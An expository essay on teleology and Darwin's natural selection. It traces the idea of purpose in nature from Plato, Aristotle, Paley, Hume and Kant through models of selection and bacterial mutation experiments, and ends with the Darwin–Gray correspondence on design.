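# Natural selection without purpose: Darwin and the philosophical dispute over ends in nature

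## What did purpose in nature mean before Darwin?

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because heritable variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce. Charles Darwin used it in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) to explain why living things fit their surroundings, and his explanation needed no designer, foresight or final aim. Philosophers and biologists still disagree about whether it removed purpose from biology, gave it a new basis, or left room for a designer at an earlier stage. Most of the terms they use are older than Darwin, and several go back to Plato and Aristotle.

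Teleology means explaining a thing by the end or purpose it serves. Saying that the heart exists to pump blood is a teleological explanation, while describing how heart muscle contracts is a mechanical one. Aristotle called the purpose for which a thing exists or happens its "final cause". Such explanations make many biologists uneasy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr identified four reasons for this, among them that a later result seems to cause an earlier state, and that talk of purpose seems to attribute a mind to things that have none.

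In modern biology, an adaptation is a trait that suits an organism to its way of life and that natural selection shaped because it did so. Writers before Darwin had only the first part of this definition. They could see that a fish's eye is suited to seeing underwater, and they argued about where that fit came from.

### Ends from outside and ends from within

In the *Timaeus*, Plato traced the order of the world to a divine Craftsman, or Demiurge. As the philosopher Michael Ruse recounts in *Darwin and Design*, this Craftsman was good, wanted his work to be as excellent as its nature would allow, and followed an eternal model in building the universe as a living thing with a soul and intelligence. On this view, an animal has a purpose in much the way a table does, because its maker had a goal in mind.

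Plato's pupil Aristotle, in *Physics, Book 2*, moved the source of ends into the organism. A plant or an animal, unlike a bed or a coat, has within it a source of its own movement and growth. Aristotle borrowed an example from an earlier thinker, Antiphon: if a wooden bed were planted in the ground and the rotting timber sent up a shoot, wood would come up, not another bed. A tree develops its own shape as it grows, whereas the bed got its shape from a carpenter.

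Growth is the clearest case of such an inner end. For Aristotle, a seedling's nature lies in the mature form it grows towards rather than in what it grew from. He distinguished four kinds of answer to the question "why?": what a thing consists of (the bronze of a statue), its form (the ratio of two to one that makes an octave), what started the change (the father of a child), and what it is for (health, when someone goes walking to keep well). In a living thing the form and the end coincide, since the adult plant is both the pattern of the growth and what the growth is for. The earlier stages and the separate parts serve that end. Leaves grow to shade the fruit, and roots grow down rather than up for nourishment.

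Aristotle thought nature could have purposes without anyone planning them. Spiders and swallows build without deliberating, and he thought that using a skill doesn't involve deliberation either. If the art of shipbuilding were in the timber, he argued, the timber would produce ships by nature. His best illustration of how nature works was a doctor who treats himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly classes Plato's teleology as dependent on a mind and Aristotle's as naturalistic, although later writers often conflated the two.

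Aristotle also knew of an account that dispenses with ends. On this account, rain falls because rising vapour cools, not to make the corn grow, though the corn happens to benefit. Front teeth might come up sharp and back teeth broad by the same sort of necessity. Animals whose parts happened to suit them would then have survived while the others perished, as the earlier philosopher Empedocles supposed his "man-faced ox-progeny" had. Aristotle replied that coincidences are rare, whereas teeth come up in the same way always or nearly always. Since he held that things happen either by coincidence or for an end, he concluded that teeth come up for an end.

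The weak step is the claim that those are the only two options. Winter rain is regular too, so by the same reasoning it must fall for an end, and Ruse thinks Aristotle did believe that rain exists to fertilise the ground. The appeal to regularity also fails to address much of what Empedocles proposed. He was speculating about how well-formed animals first arose, and the regular growth of teeth in their descendants is little evidence about that.

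Christian theologians combined Aristotle's observation with Plato's conclusion. Thomas Aquinas argued in the thirteenth century that bodies without intelligence regularly act for an end, and that an intelligent being must therefore direct them, as an archer directs an arrow. By the seventeenth century many natural philosophers had stopped looking for ends in physics. Robert Boyle, a physicist and philosopher, compared the world to the great clock at Strasbourg, which runs without further help from its maker. Organisms were harder to explain without ends, because the eye still seemed to be for seeing. Boyle allowed naturalists to infer an organ's use from its structure, but left it to theology to infer a designer from that use. Ruse calls this an uneasy compromise, though he grants that some good biology came out of it.

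### Paley's watch

William Paley, an English archdeacon, gave the classic statement of the design argument in *Natural Theology* (1802). He imagines striking his foot against a stone while crossing a heath. If asked how the stone came to be there, he might answer that it had lain there for ever. He could not give that answer about a watch, because its parts work together towards a use. A coiled spring pulls a chain, the chain turns a train of wheels, and the wheels move a pointer at an even rate. If the parts had differed in shape, size or order, the watch would not tell the time. The materials also suit their tasks, since brass wheels do not rust and the glass over the face lets the owner see the hour. Paley concludes that the watch must have had a maker "who comprehended its construction, and designed its use".

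Paley then argues that the watch still implies a maker even if the finder has never seen anyone make one, if it keeps bad time, or if some of its parts have no known use. Nobody, he thinks, would accept the explanation that the metal had to take some arrangement and happened to take this one. An appeal to the "laws of metallic nature" would not help either, since in his view a law only describes how some agent acts.

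Paley next supposes that the watch contains machinery for producing another watch like itself. He thinks this should only raise our opinion of its maker, though it seems to concede something to those who say that animals come from parents and need no maker. The parent watch produces a copy but did not design the arrangement it passes on, just as a stream may grind corn without having built the mill. Extending the ancestry backwards does not remove the need for a designer either, he argues, because an infinite chain can no more support itself than a chain of ten links. He allows that lengthening a series can make a difference when each added term brings it nearer to a limit, but he sees no such approach in a line of watches. In his example each watch resembles the one before, and he does not consider what would follow if the copies varied.

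Paley then turns to living things, writing that every mark of contrivance in the watch also exists in nature, and to a far greater degree. His chief example is the eye, which he compares to a telescope. Light entering an eye from water needs a more convex surface to bend it into focus than light entering from air, and a fish's lens is in fact much rounder than a land animal's. An instrument-maker who understood optics would have done the same. Paley concludes that we have just as much evidence that someone made the eye for seeing as that someone made the telescope to help the eye.

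Paley's argument can be read as an analogy or as an inference to the best explanation, which accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Ruse condenses it to an analogy: someone designed the watch, the eye is just like the watch, so someone designed the eye. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the argument from design as the best explanation of adaptation that anyone had before Darwin. Paley's text gives some support to both readings, and he does speak of "the analogy" between eye and telescope, but the best-explanation reading fits better. He insists that the inference would hold for someone who had never known a watchmaker, so it cannot rest on past experience of watches and their makers. He also spends much of his first two chapters eliminating rival explanations.

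Paley claimed more certainty for his argument than it has as either an analogy or an inference to the best explanation. He called his conclusion "invincible" and said that there cannot be design without a designer. The second claim is true by definition, but it does not settle the dispute, which is over whether the fit of an organ to its use counts as design. How we classify the argument matters because a critic can weaken an analogy by pointing out differences between the things compared, but needs a better explanation to answer an inference to the best explanation.

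### Hume's objections

The Scottish philosopher David Hume attacked the design argument in *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, well before Paley restated it. He wrote most of the book in 1751–2, but friends dissuaded him from publishing it, and it appeared in 1779, three years after his death. In it, Cleanthes defends design against Philo, a sceptic whom most readers take for Hume's main spokesman. Cleanthes describes the world as one great machine made up of countless smaller ones, and he reasons that since its workings resemble things people design, its cause must resemble a human mind.

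Hume's Philo first questions how closely the world resembles a house. We infer a builder from a house because we have seen builders put up houses, and our confidence should drop as the cases grow less alike. The circulation of blood in frogs and fish makes it likely, but not certain, that blood circulates in humans, and people who inferred that sap circulates in plants were wrong. Nobody has watched a world begin, and we have only one universe to observe. Thought is one cause among many in nature, alongside heat and attraction, and Philo asks why "this little agitation of the brain" should be the model for everything.

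Cleanthes fairly replies that stairs are plainly made for legs to climb, and legs are about as plainly suited to walking, so the likeness is hardly slight. He admits that the inference about legs is less certain but denies that this makes it guesswork. Philo's objection weakens a conclusion about the universe as a whole more than one about eyes and legs, and Paley later based his argument on organs.

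Philo then asks what sort of designer the analogy would support if it held. A fine ship might lead us to admire its carpenter, until we found him a dull workman who had copied an art that others improved over ages of trial and error. Many worlds might likewise have been "botched and bungled" before this one. Several gods may have shared the work, as men do when they build a city. For all the evidence shows, Hume has Philo say, the world could be the first crude attempt of an infant deity who then abandoned it in shame. Cleanthes answers that all these suppositions still involve design, and that this is enough for him. He is right on that point, because the objection undermines the designer's unity, perfection and infinite power, but not the inference from adaptation to some mind.

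Philo offers an alternative to mind, adapted from the ancient philosopher Epicurus. He supposes that a finite number of particles in constant motion, given unlimited time, will run through every possible arrangement. Most arrangements collapse at once, but some happen to hold together and last. Anything that lasts must have parts that suit one another and their surroundings, so a world of lasting things will look designed even though nobody designed it. It is therefore useless to marvel that an animal's parts fit together, because an animal whose parts did not fit could not survive. The Roman poet Lucretius had told a similar story, in which the earth first produced monsters that lacked feet or mouths and could neither feed nor mate.

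Hume has Cleanthes object to Philo's hypothesis. Survival may require some organs, but Cleanthes points out that people could subsist without two eyes and two ears, and that the human race would not have died out for want of horses, camels or the magnetic compass. The camels and compasses are evidence only that people find uses for things. The second eye is harder to explain, because it belongs to the animal and serves it well without being strictly necessary. Philo concedes that his hypothesis is "incomplete and imperfect".

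Hume lacked a mechanism that produces adaptation. His Epicurean hypothesis includes a filter that removes unstable arrangements, but new ones arise only from the blind shuffling of matter. When a form fails, its matter falls back into irregular motion and nothing carries over to the next attempt. Small advantages therefore cannot build up over generations, and an eye can appear only when chance assembles a whole animal that can live. In Philo's story of the shipwrights, improvements do accumulate slowly through trial and error, but this depends on workmen. Many readers have seen the Epicurean hypothesis as a possible foreshadowing of Darwin, but it resembles his theory only in having a filter.

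This gap may explain the book's odd ending. In the last part, Philo grants that the cause of order in the universe probably bears "some remote analogy to human intelligence". Ruse thinks Hume was caught by the problem of inference to the best explanation, because he could show what was wrong with design but had no better explanation to offer. Peter Millican, who prepared an edition of Hume's text, doubts that Philo's concession amounts to much. A passage Hume added when he was dying describes a rotting turnip in nearly the same words, which would make the analogy too remote to support any religion.

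### Kant's natural purposes

Immanuel Kant distinguished organisms from machines in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790). He called an organism a "natural purpose", a thing whose parts are each both cause and effect of the others. A tree produces its leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive. The tree also builds itself up as it grows and produces other trees of its kind. The wheels of a watch move one another but do not make one another, and a broken watch does not mend itself. On Kant's account, then, the watch comparison Paley relied on twelve years later leaves out the features that make something an organism. Paley's imaginary watch-making watch supplies one of them, reproduction, but its parts still do not form and maintain each other.

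Kant held that human beings can make sense of a living thing only by judging it as if it had a purpose. He did not conclude that some mind had made organisms, or that nature really has aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his view as saying that the teleology is only apparent and comes from the limits of our faculties. An anatomist who asks what a newly found organ is for is following a rule of inquiry, which may lead to discoveries about how the organ works but cannot show that anyone intended it. Some chemists and physiologists of the early nineteenth century took this approach, looking for physical and chemical processes in the organism while treating it as both means and end.

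Isaac Newton had explained the motions of the planets by laws that involve no purposes, but the same limits led Kant to think it absurd even to hope that another Newton would one day do this for the production of a single blade of grass. His claim was about what humans could come to understand. He did not say he had proved that nature contains no such mechanism, but he gave his readers no reason to look for one.

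Aristotle had not needed to explain how animals came to be so well adapted, since he believed that their kinds had always existed. Darwin needed an explanation because he held that species had descended from other species, and descent alone does not explain why the descendants are so well adapted. In the introduction to the *Origin* he wrote that a naturalist must also show how species acquired "that perfection of structure and co-adaptation" which we admire in them. This raised the question of what, other than intention, could explain adaptation.

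## How does natural selection produce adaptation without foresight?

Natural selection changes a population when individuals vary, offspring tend to inherit the variations, and the variations affect how many offspring each individual leaves. In the sooty woods of industrial England, for example, some peppered moths were dark and others pale, and the young resembled their parents in colour. Birds found the pale moths more easily on blackened bark, so the dark form became common within decades.

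The change stops if any one of these conditions is missing. If every moth is pale, birds cannot alter the colour of the population by eating some of them. If soot stains the wings of some moths, the stained survivors will still have pale young. If birds catch both colours equally often, only chance will shift the proportions. All three conditions concern what organisms are like and what happens to them now, and none involves a goal.

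### Fitness and inclusive fitness

Fitness is the expected reproductive success of a variant, relative to its rivals, in a given environment. The word "expected" keeps the theory from being circular. If fitness meant the number of offspring an organism actually left, then "fitter organisms leave more offspring" would be true by definition and explain nothing. An organism can also be fit but unlucky, as when lightning kills the stronger of two deer before it breeds. Ciprian Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* describes a popular answer to this problem, treating fitness as a propensity to leave various numbers of offspring, each with its own probability. Similarly, a fair coin has a propensity to land heads half the time, even if it lands tails three times in a row.

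Fitness combines everything that helps or hinders reproduction, so it can hide the separate effects. Jeler revisits an example from another philosopher, Elliott Sober, in which one type of animal is more vulnerable to disease, a second is more vulnerable to predators, and the two risks balance exactly. Both types have the same fitness, yet disease keeps removing more of the first and predators more of the second. Sober concluded that there is plenty of selection in this population. Jeler agrees, and argues that we should define selection by whether a trait causes differences in reproduction, not by differences in overall fitness. This matters for adaptation because we can't tell from overall fitness alone which trait spread through its own effects. Overall fitness is enough, however, to predict how the proportions of each type will change.

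Some organisms seem to work against their own fitness. A worker honeybee usually raises her mother's young and leaves none of her own, and Darwin saw sterile insects as a serious difficulty for his theory. The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the standard solution in 1964 with inclusive fitness, which also counts an organism's effects on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness. Relatedness is roughly the chance that a relative carries a copy of a given gene because both inherited it from the same recent ancestor. For full siblings in most animals, it is one half.

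Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping relatives spreads when rb > c, where r is relatedness, b is the number of extra offspring the relative gains and c is the number the helper loses. Suppose a bird raises one fewer chick because she helps her full sister, who raises three more as a result. Full sisters have a relatedness of one half, so rb is 1.5, which is greater than 1, and the gene spreads. The bird doesn't have to know which relatives share her genes or want anything for them.

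### How a small advantage spreads

The arithmetic is simplest for organisms such as bacteria that carry one copy of each gene. Suppose that a fraction p of the population has a certain variant, and that its bearers leave 1 + s offspring for every one that the others leave. After a generation the bearers count for p(1 + s) and the rest for 1 − p, which makes 1 + ps in all. The variant's new share is therefore

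p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + ps)

The share of the others is (1 − p) / (1 + ps). Dividing one share by the other gives the odds of finding the variant, and the term 1 + ps cancels:

p′ / (1 − p′) = (1 + s) × p / (1 − p)

The odds thus grow by the factor 1 + s every generation, as money grows at compound interest. A variant that makes up 1% of the population has odds of 1 to 99. To reach 99% it needs odds of 99 to 1, which are 9,801 times greater. With an advantage of 1% (s = 0.01), this takes about 924 generations, which is less than two weeks for bacteria that divide every twenty minutes and about 23,000 years for a species with a generation of twenty-five years.

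The spread is slow at first and fastest in the middle. A variant takes about 71 generations to go from 1% to 2%, but only about four to go from 50% to 51%. The formula leaves out chance, which matters most when a variant is rare. J. B. S. Haldane, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of selection, calculated in 1927 that a single new copy with a small advantage s has only about a 2s chance of escaping early loss. With s = 0.01 that is 2%, so most useful mutations disappear before selection can spread them.

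### Cumulative selection

An eye needs many changes, and the formula covers only one. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins used a short computer program to show how much difference accumulating small gains makes. The program's target was a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL", which has 28 characters including spaces. Someone typing at random on 27 keys would have about a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of producing it in a single attempt. Dawkins's program started with a random string, made many copies with occasional errors, and repeated the process with the copy that most resembled the target. Its first run reached the line in 43 generations.

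A simpler procedure shows why the difference is so large. Suppose we redraw each wrong letter at random and leave each right one alone (Dawkins's program did not lock letters like this). A letter takes 27 draws on average, but all 28 positions change in parallel, so the whole line takes a little over a hundred rounds. Hume's Epicurean hypothesis resembles the single attempt, because a failed arrangement passes nothing on to the next.

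As Dawkins himself pointed out, the program misrepresents evolution by using a fixed target. It compares each string with a phrase that does not yet exist in the population, and favors gibberish that is slightly closer to that phrase. In nature, a slightly better light-sensitive patch spreads only if it helps the animals that have it, not because it is closer to a finished eye. The program also makes every correct letter useful regardless of the other letters, whereas a change to an organism may help only in combination with others. It shows that accumulating small changes is powerful, but it assumes that a path of useful steps exists.

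In *A Pessimistic Estimate of the Time Required for an Eye to Evolve* (1994), Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger looked for a path of small improvements that could produce an eye. They started with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent protective layer and a layer of dark pigment. The patch sinks into a pit, which lets the animal tell roughly where light comes from. The pit's opening then narrows, which sharpens the image, as in a pinhole camera. Finally, a region of denser protein in the transparent tissue becomes a lens. Nilsson and Pelger divided the changes into steps of 1% in some length, width or protein density, and required every step to sharpen vision. They needed 1,829 steps to reach an eye like a fish's, with the round lens that had impressed Paley.

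To estimate how long the sequence would take, they assumed that half of the variation in a feature was heritable, that individuals typically differed from the average by 1%, and that selection was weak, with an intensity of 0.01. Multiplying these three values gives a change of 0.005% per generation. At that rate, the whole sequence takes just under 364,000 generations, or less than half a million years for a small animal that breeds once a year.

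Nilsson and Pelger worked out the model's sequence of eye stages themselves and calculated how well each stage would form an image. The model is often called a simulation, an error that *The Evolution of Complex Organs* corrects in a figure caption. No virtual eyes mutated and competed in a computer. They took the light-sensitive cells as given and left out the nerves and brain that process the image. They also assumed that suitable variation was always available and that sharper vision always helped. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* presents a tool for varying the model's assumptions, and its preliminary results support the original estimate.

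The result is good evidence that the geometry of the eye is no obstacle to gradual evolution. It is not evidence that any particular lineage took this route, but living animals show that several of the stages work. Limpets see with simple cups, and the nautilus sees with a pinhole. Unlike the weasel program, the model never compares a stage with the finished eye. Each step benefits the animal by sharpening its vision.

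### Four claims in "no purpose"

When people say that evolution has no purpose, they may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is not always evidence for the others.

People who say that natural selection lacks foresight may mean that explaining adaptation does not require a designer, which is a weaker claim than that no designer exists. The formula and the eye model support the weaker claim because they contain only variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. Darwin said that a complex organ would count against it if the organ could not have formed by numerous small modifications, each of them useful.

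A second claim is that variation does not arise because it will be useful. This could be false even if there were no designer. For example, bacteria might have a chemical mechanism that responds to a poison by producing the mutation that protects against it. Natural selection would then explain much less of the adaptation, because the mechanism would supply the useful variant directly. Experiments can test whether such mechanisms exist.

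Selection cannot favour a trait for its future benefits. The number of offspring an animal leaves depends on what its traits do during its life, not on how they might help its remote descendants. Dinosaurs that could not fly had feathers, so feathers must first have spread for some reason other than flight, perhaps warmth or display. Selection can also fail to reach a better arrangement when the steps towards it would be harmful. In the vertebrate eye, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap, which causes a blind spot, whereas in the octopus they run behind the cells. Some biologists think the vertebrate layout has advantages of its own, but the blind spot is still a drawback, and an animal with a half-reversed retina would probably see worse than its rivals.

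The last claim is that evolution is not directed towards an end state. A process can lack foresight and still tend towards an end state, as water does when it runs down to the sea. In the eye model, vision improves only because Nilsson and Pelger treated sharper vision as useful at every step. Fish populations that colonise dark caves often lose their eyes over many generations, because eyes take a lot of energy to build and no longer help. A long-run trend in evolution, if there is one, would not by itself show that anything was steering it towards an end state.

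### Testing whether mutations respond to need

Biologists used bacteria to test the second claim. When a virus attacks a cloudy culture of bacteria, the liquid clears as the cells die. Hours or days later it often turns cloudy again with bacteria that resist the virus, and their descendants resist it too. Contact with the virus seems to have made some cells resistant, but a few resistant mutants may have been there already, and the virus may only have killed the rest. In *Mutations of bacteria from virus sensitivity to virus resistance*, Luria and Delbrück (1943) found a way to decide between these explanations, even though biologists could then detect a resistant cell only by exposing it to the virus.

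They compared how much the number of survivors varies from one culture to the next. If each cell has the same small chance of becoming resistant on contact with the virus, the number of survivors follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. If resistance comes from earlier mutations, a mutant that arises late leaves few descendants by the time the virus arrives, while one that arises early leaves many. Most cultures should then have few survivors, and a small number should have very many. Luria thought of the test while watching a colleague lose repeatedly at a slot machine and then hit the jackpot.

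Robert Robbins, who introduced a 2001 reprint of Luria and Delbrück, illustrates the reasoning with 64 bacteria, of which 12 are resistant and belong to two families. If we mix the bacteria and divide them at random into eight groups of eight, the mean is 1.5 resistant cells per group and the variance is usually also close to 1.5. If we keep relatives together, two groups contain eight and four resistant cells and the other six contain none. The mean is still 1.5, but the variance rises to 7.75.

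Luria first took repeated samples from a single culture to check that his counting method did not add variation. In three such experiments the mean numbers of resistant bacteria were 16.7, 51.4 and 3.3, and the variances were 15, 27 and 3.8. He then grew separate cultures, starting each with so few bacteria that it was very unlikely to contain a resistant one. In one experiment with twenty cultures the mean was 11.35 and the variance was 694. Eleven of the twenty samples had no resistant bacteria, and one had 107.

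The method also gave an estimate of how often the mutation occurs. If mutations are rare and independent, the proportion of cultures with none should be e⁻ᵐ, where m is the average number of mutations per culture. In the largest experiment of this kind, 29 of 87 cultures had no resistant bacteria. That is a third, or about e⁻¹·¹, so there were about 1.1 mutations per culture. Each culture held about 240 million bacteria, which gives a rate of roughly three mutations per billion cell divisions.

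In most experiments, the variation was even greater than the mutation theory predicted. Luria and Delbrück suggested that some of the excess came from unusually early mutations, and that actively growing bacteria might mutate more often than crowded ones. More importantly, the test could only show that some inherited difference arose before exposure to the virus. The mutants may have been merely predisposed to survive, and contact with the virus may then have completed the change.

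Joshua and Esther Lederberg closed this gap by obtaining resistant bacteria that had never been exposed to the virus. *Replica plating and indirect selection of bacterial mutants* (1952) describes how they pressed a plate covered with bacteria onto velveteen, then pressed the cloth onto fresh plates. The pile of the fabric transferred the cells in their original positions. When the fresh plates contained the virus, at least half of the resistant colonies, and often nearly all, grew at matching positions on several plates. If cells had become resistant by chance after contact with the virus, the colonies would have been scattered differently on each plate, so the original plate must already have held small families of resistant cells at those positions.

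The Lederbergs then went back to the original plate, which contained no virus, and took bacteria from a matching position. They grew these in virus-free broth and repeated the procedure, which they compared to choosing roosters by how well their female relatives lay. Each round raised the proportion of resistant cells about a hundredfold, and after about four rounds they had pure resistant strains. After about 100 further generations, they tested 886 colonies from one strain and 447 from another, and every colony resisted the virus. They did the same with the antibiotic streptomycin in six rounds. Bacteria selected for streptomycin resistance were still sensitive to the virus, and vice versa, so the handling itself had not caused the resistance.

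### The case for directed mutation

In 1988 John Cairns, Julie Overbaugh and Stephan Miller argued in *The Origin of Mutants* that these experiments could not settle the question, because a virus kills sensitive bacteria too quickly for them to respond with a helpful mutation, even if they were able to. They instead starved bacteria that could not digest lactose, spreading them on plates where lactose was the only food. Mutants that could digest it kept appearing for days, while mutants for an unrelated trait did not seem to accumulate. They suggested that bacteria might have some way of choosing which mutations to produce.

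Later experiments, many of them on a strain that Cairns developed with Patricia Foster, undermined that suggestion. Other researchers found that starving cells also acquired mutations in genes unrelated to lactose. On one explanation, starvation raises the mutation rate generally, and we notice the lactose mutants because only they can grow. Maisnier-Patin and Roth (2015), in *The Origin of Mutants Under Selection*, argued that selection may explain the results without a raised mutation rate. The damaged gene in the strain still works slightly, so cells that happen to have extra copies of it can grow a little on lactose. As they grow, the number of copies in the population increases, and so does the chance that an ordinary mutation will repair one of them. Supporters of the two explanations have argued at length over which is right, but neither explanation requires mutations directed at the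 lactose gene.

Bacteria have at least one mechanism that produces useful heritable changes in response to a threat. In the CRISPR-Cas system, a cell stores a piece of an invading virus's DNA in its own genome, and its descendants can use it to recognise the same virus. *A Frameshift Mutation in wcaJ Associated with Phage Resistance in Klebsiella pneumoniae* (2020) gives this as an example of Lamarckian immunity, acquired from the environment and inherited. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, note that Luria and Delbrück's results might have been harder to interpret with a different strain, given what biologists now know about bacterial defences. The second claim therefore holds for ordinary mutations but not for CRISPR-Cas. Natural selection can explain this specialised system, since cells with a working version survive attacks that kill others. The system also responds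 to a virus that is already present, so it gives no foresight of future ones.

### Bias without direction

Some mutations are more likely than others, although biologists often call mutation random. Each of DNA's four bases can change into any of the other three, and one of these changes is a transition, a swap between chemically similar bases. If all changes were equally common, transitions would make up about 33% of single-base mutations. In the gut bacterium *E. coli* they make up about 54%, according to Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*. Hershberg and Petrov (2010), in *Evidence That Mutation Is Universally Biased towards AT in Bacteria*, found that mutation in several groups of bacteria consistently favoured the bases A and T over G and C, even in groups whose genomes are rich in G and C.

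Mutation can be biased without responding to need, just as a loaded die favors six whether or not the player needs one. Biases still influence evolution, because selection can only spread the variants that occur. Sane and colleagues engineered *E. coli* strains with biases ranging from 97% transitions to 98% transversions, the other type of single-base substitution, and reported that changing the bias alters the mix of helpful and harmful mutations. They were testing the idea that a population that has used up the helpful mutations of its common type may gain from a change of bias, because it then samples mutations that were previously rare.

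In the thale cress, *Arabidopsis thaliana*, the chance of a mutation may not be wholly independent of its effect on fitness. Monroe, Srikant and colleagues (2022), in *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana*, reported that mutations are rarer within genes, especially essential ones, than in the DNA between genes. They linked this to chemical marks on the DNA and its packaging that seem to protect the genes. If they are right, mutations are less common where they would do the most harm.

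The finding is disputed. The 2023 review *Mutation bias and adaptation in bacteria* describes critics' evidence that many of the reported mutations were sequencing errors, which tend to occur in the regions that appeared most mutable. Monroe and his colleagues replied that their conclusions hold despite the errors, and published a correction in July 2023. Charlesworth and Jensen (2022), in *Population Genetic Considerations Regarding Evidence for Biased Mutation Rates in Arabidopsis thaliana*, challenged the evidence from wild populations, which relied on Tajima's *D*, a statistic that is lower when a population has an excess of rare variants. Selection against harmful mutations keeps variants within genes rare, and Charlesworth and Jensen showed that this could in principle produce the observed pattern without any difference in mutation rates.

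Even if the original finding is correct, it would not show that mutation is directed. A plant that protects its essential genes has fewer harmful mutations on average, but its circumstances do not cause it to produce the particular mutations it needs. Selection could have favoured the protective marks just as it favours enzymes that repair DNA.

### When selection lowers average fitness

In the formula for a spreading variant, the average fitness of the population is 1 + ps, which rises as p rises. But when an organism's success depends on what its neighbours do, selection does not always improve the population.

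A simple game shows how selection can work without foresight. When two cooperators meet, they have 3 offspring each, and when two defectors meet, they have 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none. If individuals meet at random and cooperators make up a fraction p of the population, a cooperator has 3p offspring on average and a defector has 1 + 4p. Defectors spread from any starting point because they always average 1 + p more offspring than cooperators.

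| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 1.40 | 1.29 |

The average falls from nearly 3 towards 1 as the defectors take over. At every stage selection favours the variant that does better at the time, but everyone in the final population does worse than the original cooperators did. Forest trees may be in a similar position. Each gains light by growing taller than its neighbours, so they all grow trunks that would be unnecessary if every tree had stayed short. Paul Turner and Lin Chao reported an experimental case in 1999, in a virus that infects bacteria. When several viruses shared a cell, variants that exploited the products of others spread, and a population consisting only of these variants reproduced less well than its ancestors had.

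The outcome changes if cooperators tend to meet each other. Suppose half of each individual's encounters are with its own type and the rest are at random, roughly as happens when full siblings interact. In an evenly divided population, cooperators now score 2.25 and defectors 2. Cooperators also stay ahead at every other mixture, so they spread and the average rises towards 3. As Hamilton's theory explains, cooperators now do better because the benefits of cooperation go mostly to individuals that carry the same gene.

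## Could a designer work through natural selection?

Natural selection needs no designer, but a designer might still have chosen the laws that govern it or caused some of the variations it acts on. Asa Gray, a Harvard botanist and orthodox Presbyterian, defended this possibility in print and in letters to Darwin from 1860 onwards. He was Darwin's strongest scientific ally in the United States and had negotiated the terms of the American edition of the *Origin*. Miles, in *Charles Darwin and Asa Gray Discuss Teleology and Design*, calls him "Darwin's dove", in contrast to Thomas Huxley, the combative "bulldog".

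### Gray's streams

Gray made his proposal in a long review of the *Origin* for the *Atlantic Monthly*, which the Darwin Correspondence Project reproduces. Nobody then knew why offspring sometimes differ from their parents. Gray argued that selection can preserve or destroy a variation but cannot create one, just as a man who dams a stream does not create the power that turns his wheel. He advised Darwin to assume, while the cause of variation remained unknown, "that variation has been led along certain beneficial lines".

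Gray compared the process to streams running down a slope. Gravity, which stands for natural selection, makes the water flow, and the water wears its own channels, but someone may still have assigned their courses. If the streams formed useful lines of irrigation in a way that gravity could not explain, he thought we should believe that someone had planned them.

The image leaves open how the planner acted. A farmer could shape the slope before the rain came, or go out later and dig. Gray listed three views of divine action he thought compatible with design: God gave matter its powers at the beginning, or did so and occasionally intervenes, or acts constantly in everything that happens. He considered the last the most Christian and suspected that Darwin preferred the first.

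Gray also denied that an organ's history has any bearing on whether someone designed it. We don't think a Newfoundland dog shows less design because it had parents, he argued, so it should make no difference if its remote ancestors were wolves. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a natural origin excludes design. It does not fully restore Paley's argument, because an inference to the best explanation is weaker when there is a good rival explanation. Gray saw no such rival, since he thought living nature came about either by design or by chance and that selection offered no third possibility. But cumulative selection differs greatly from chance, as Dawkins's program showed.

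Gray thought the most serious difficulty was the large number of useless variations. He answered that rain may be meant to water the land even though most raindrops fall back into the sea. He also doubted that useless variations were so common, since species do not vary in all directions or produce crude and useless forms.

### Darwin's replies

Darwin and Gray had been arguing about design by letter for months before Gray's proposal appeared. In Darwin's letter of 22 May 1860, the main difficulty is suffering. He could not persuade himself that a good and all-powerful God had created ichneumon wasps so that their larvae would feed inside living caterpillars. If God had not specially designed the wasps, Darwin saw no need to believe that God had specially designed the eye. Such suffering counts against a designer who is both good and all-powerful, but not against one like the infant deity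 that Hume's Philo imagined.

Darwin was inclined to think that everything results from "designed laws", with the details, good or bad, left to what we may call chance, though he added that this view did not satisfy him. Later in the letter he allowed that an omniscient Creator might have designed the laws while foreseeing every consequence, which makes it harder to say that the details lie outside the design. In his article, Gray called it "superficial and contradictory" to suppose that God designed living forms only in general. Darwin could have replied that foreseeing a result is different from intending it. Drivers know that their tyres will wear, but they do not drive in order to wear them out. This reply is weaker for an all-powerful creator, who could have chosen laws without the unwanted side effects.

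Darwin returned to the details in his letter to Gray of 3 July 1860. He wrote that when he shot a bird for food, he killed it by design, and asked whether God also designed the death of a good man struck by lightning under a tree. Many people believed so, but Darwin could not. He then asked the same about a particular swallow snapping up a particular gnat at a particular instant. He thought the man and the gnat were in the same position, and that if God designed neither death, there was no good reason to think their first birth or production must have been designed. A believer can escape this argument by accepting that God intends even the gnat's death, but then everything is equally designed, and the eye is no better evidence of a designer than the lightning is.

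After rereading Gray's article, Darwin admitted in his letter of 26 November 1860 that he was in "an utterly hopeless muddle". He could not think that the world was the result of chance, but he could not see each separate thing as the result of design either. He more clearly rejected Gray's idea that variation had been led along beneficial lines. Pigeon fanciers had bred the fantail for its abnormal tail, and on Gray's view God must have led its feathers to vary in order to gratify "the caprice of a few men". Yet if the fantail had been a wild bird that used its tail to sail before the wind, everyone would have admired the design. A structure can therefore look designed for a use even when the variations that produced it had nothing to do with that use.

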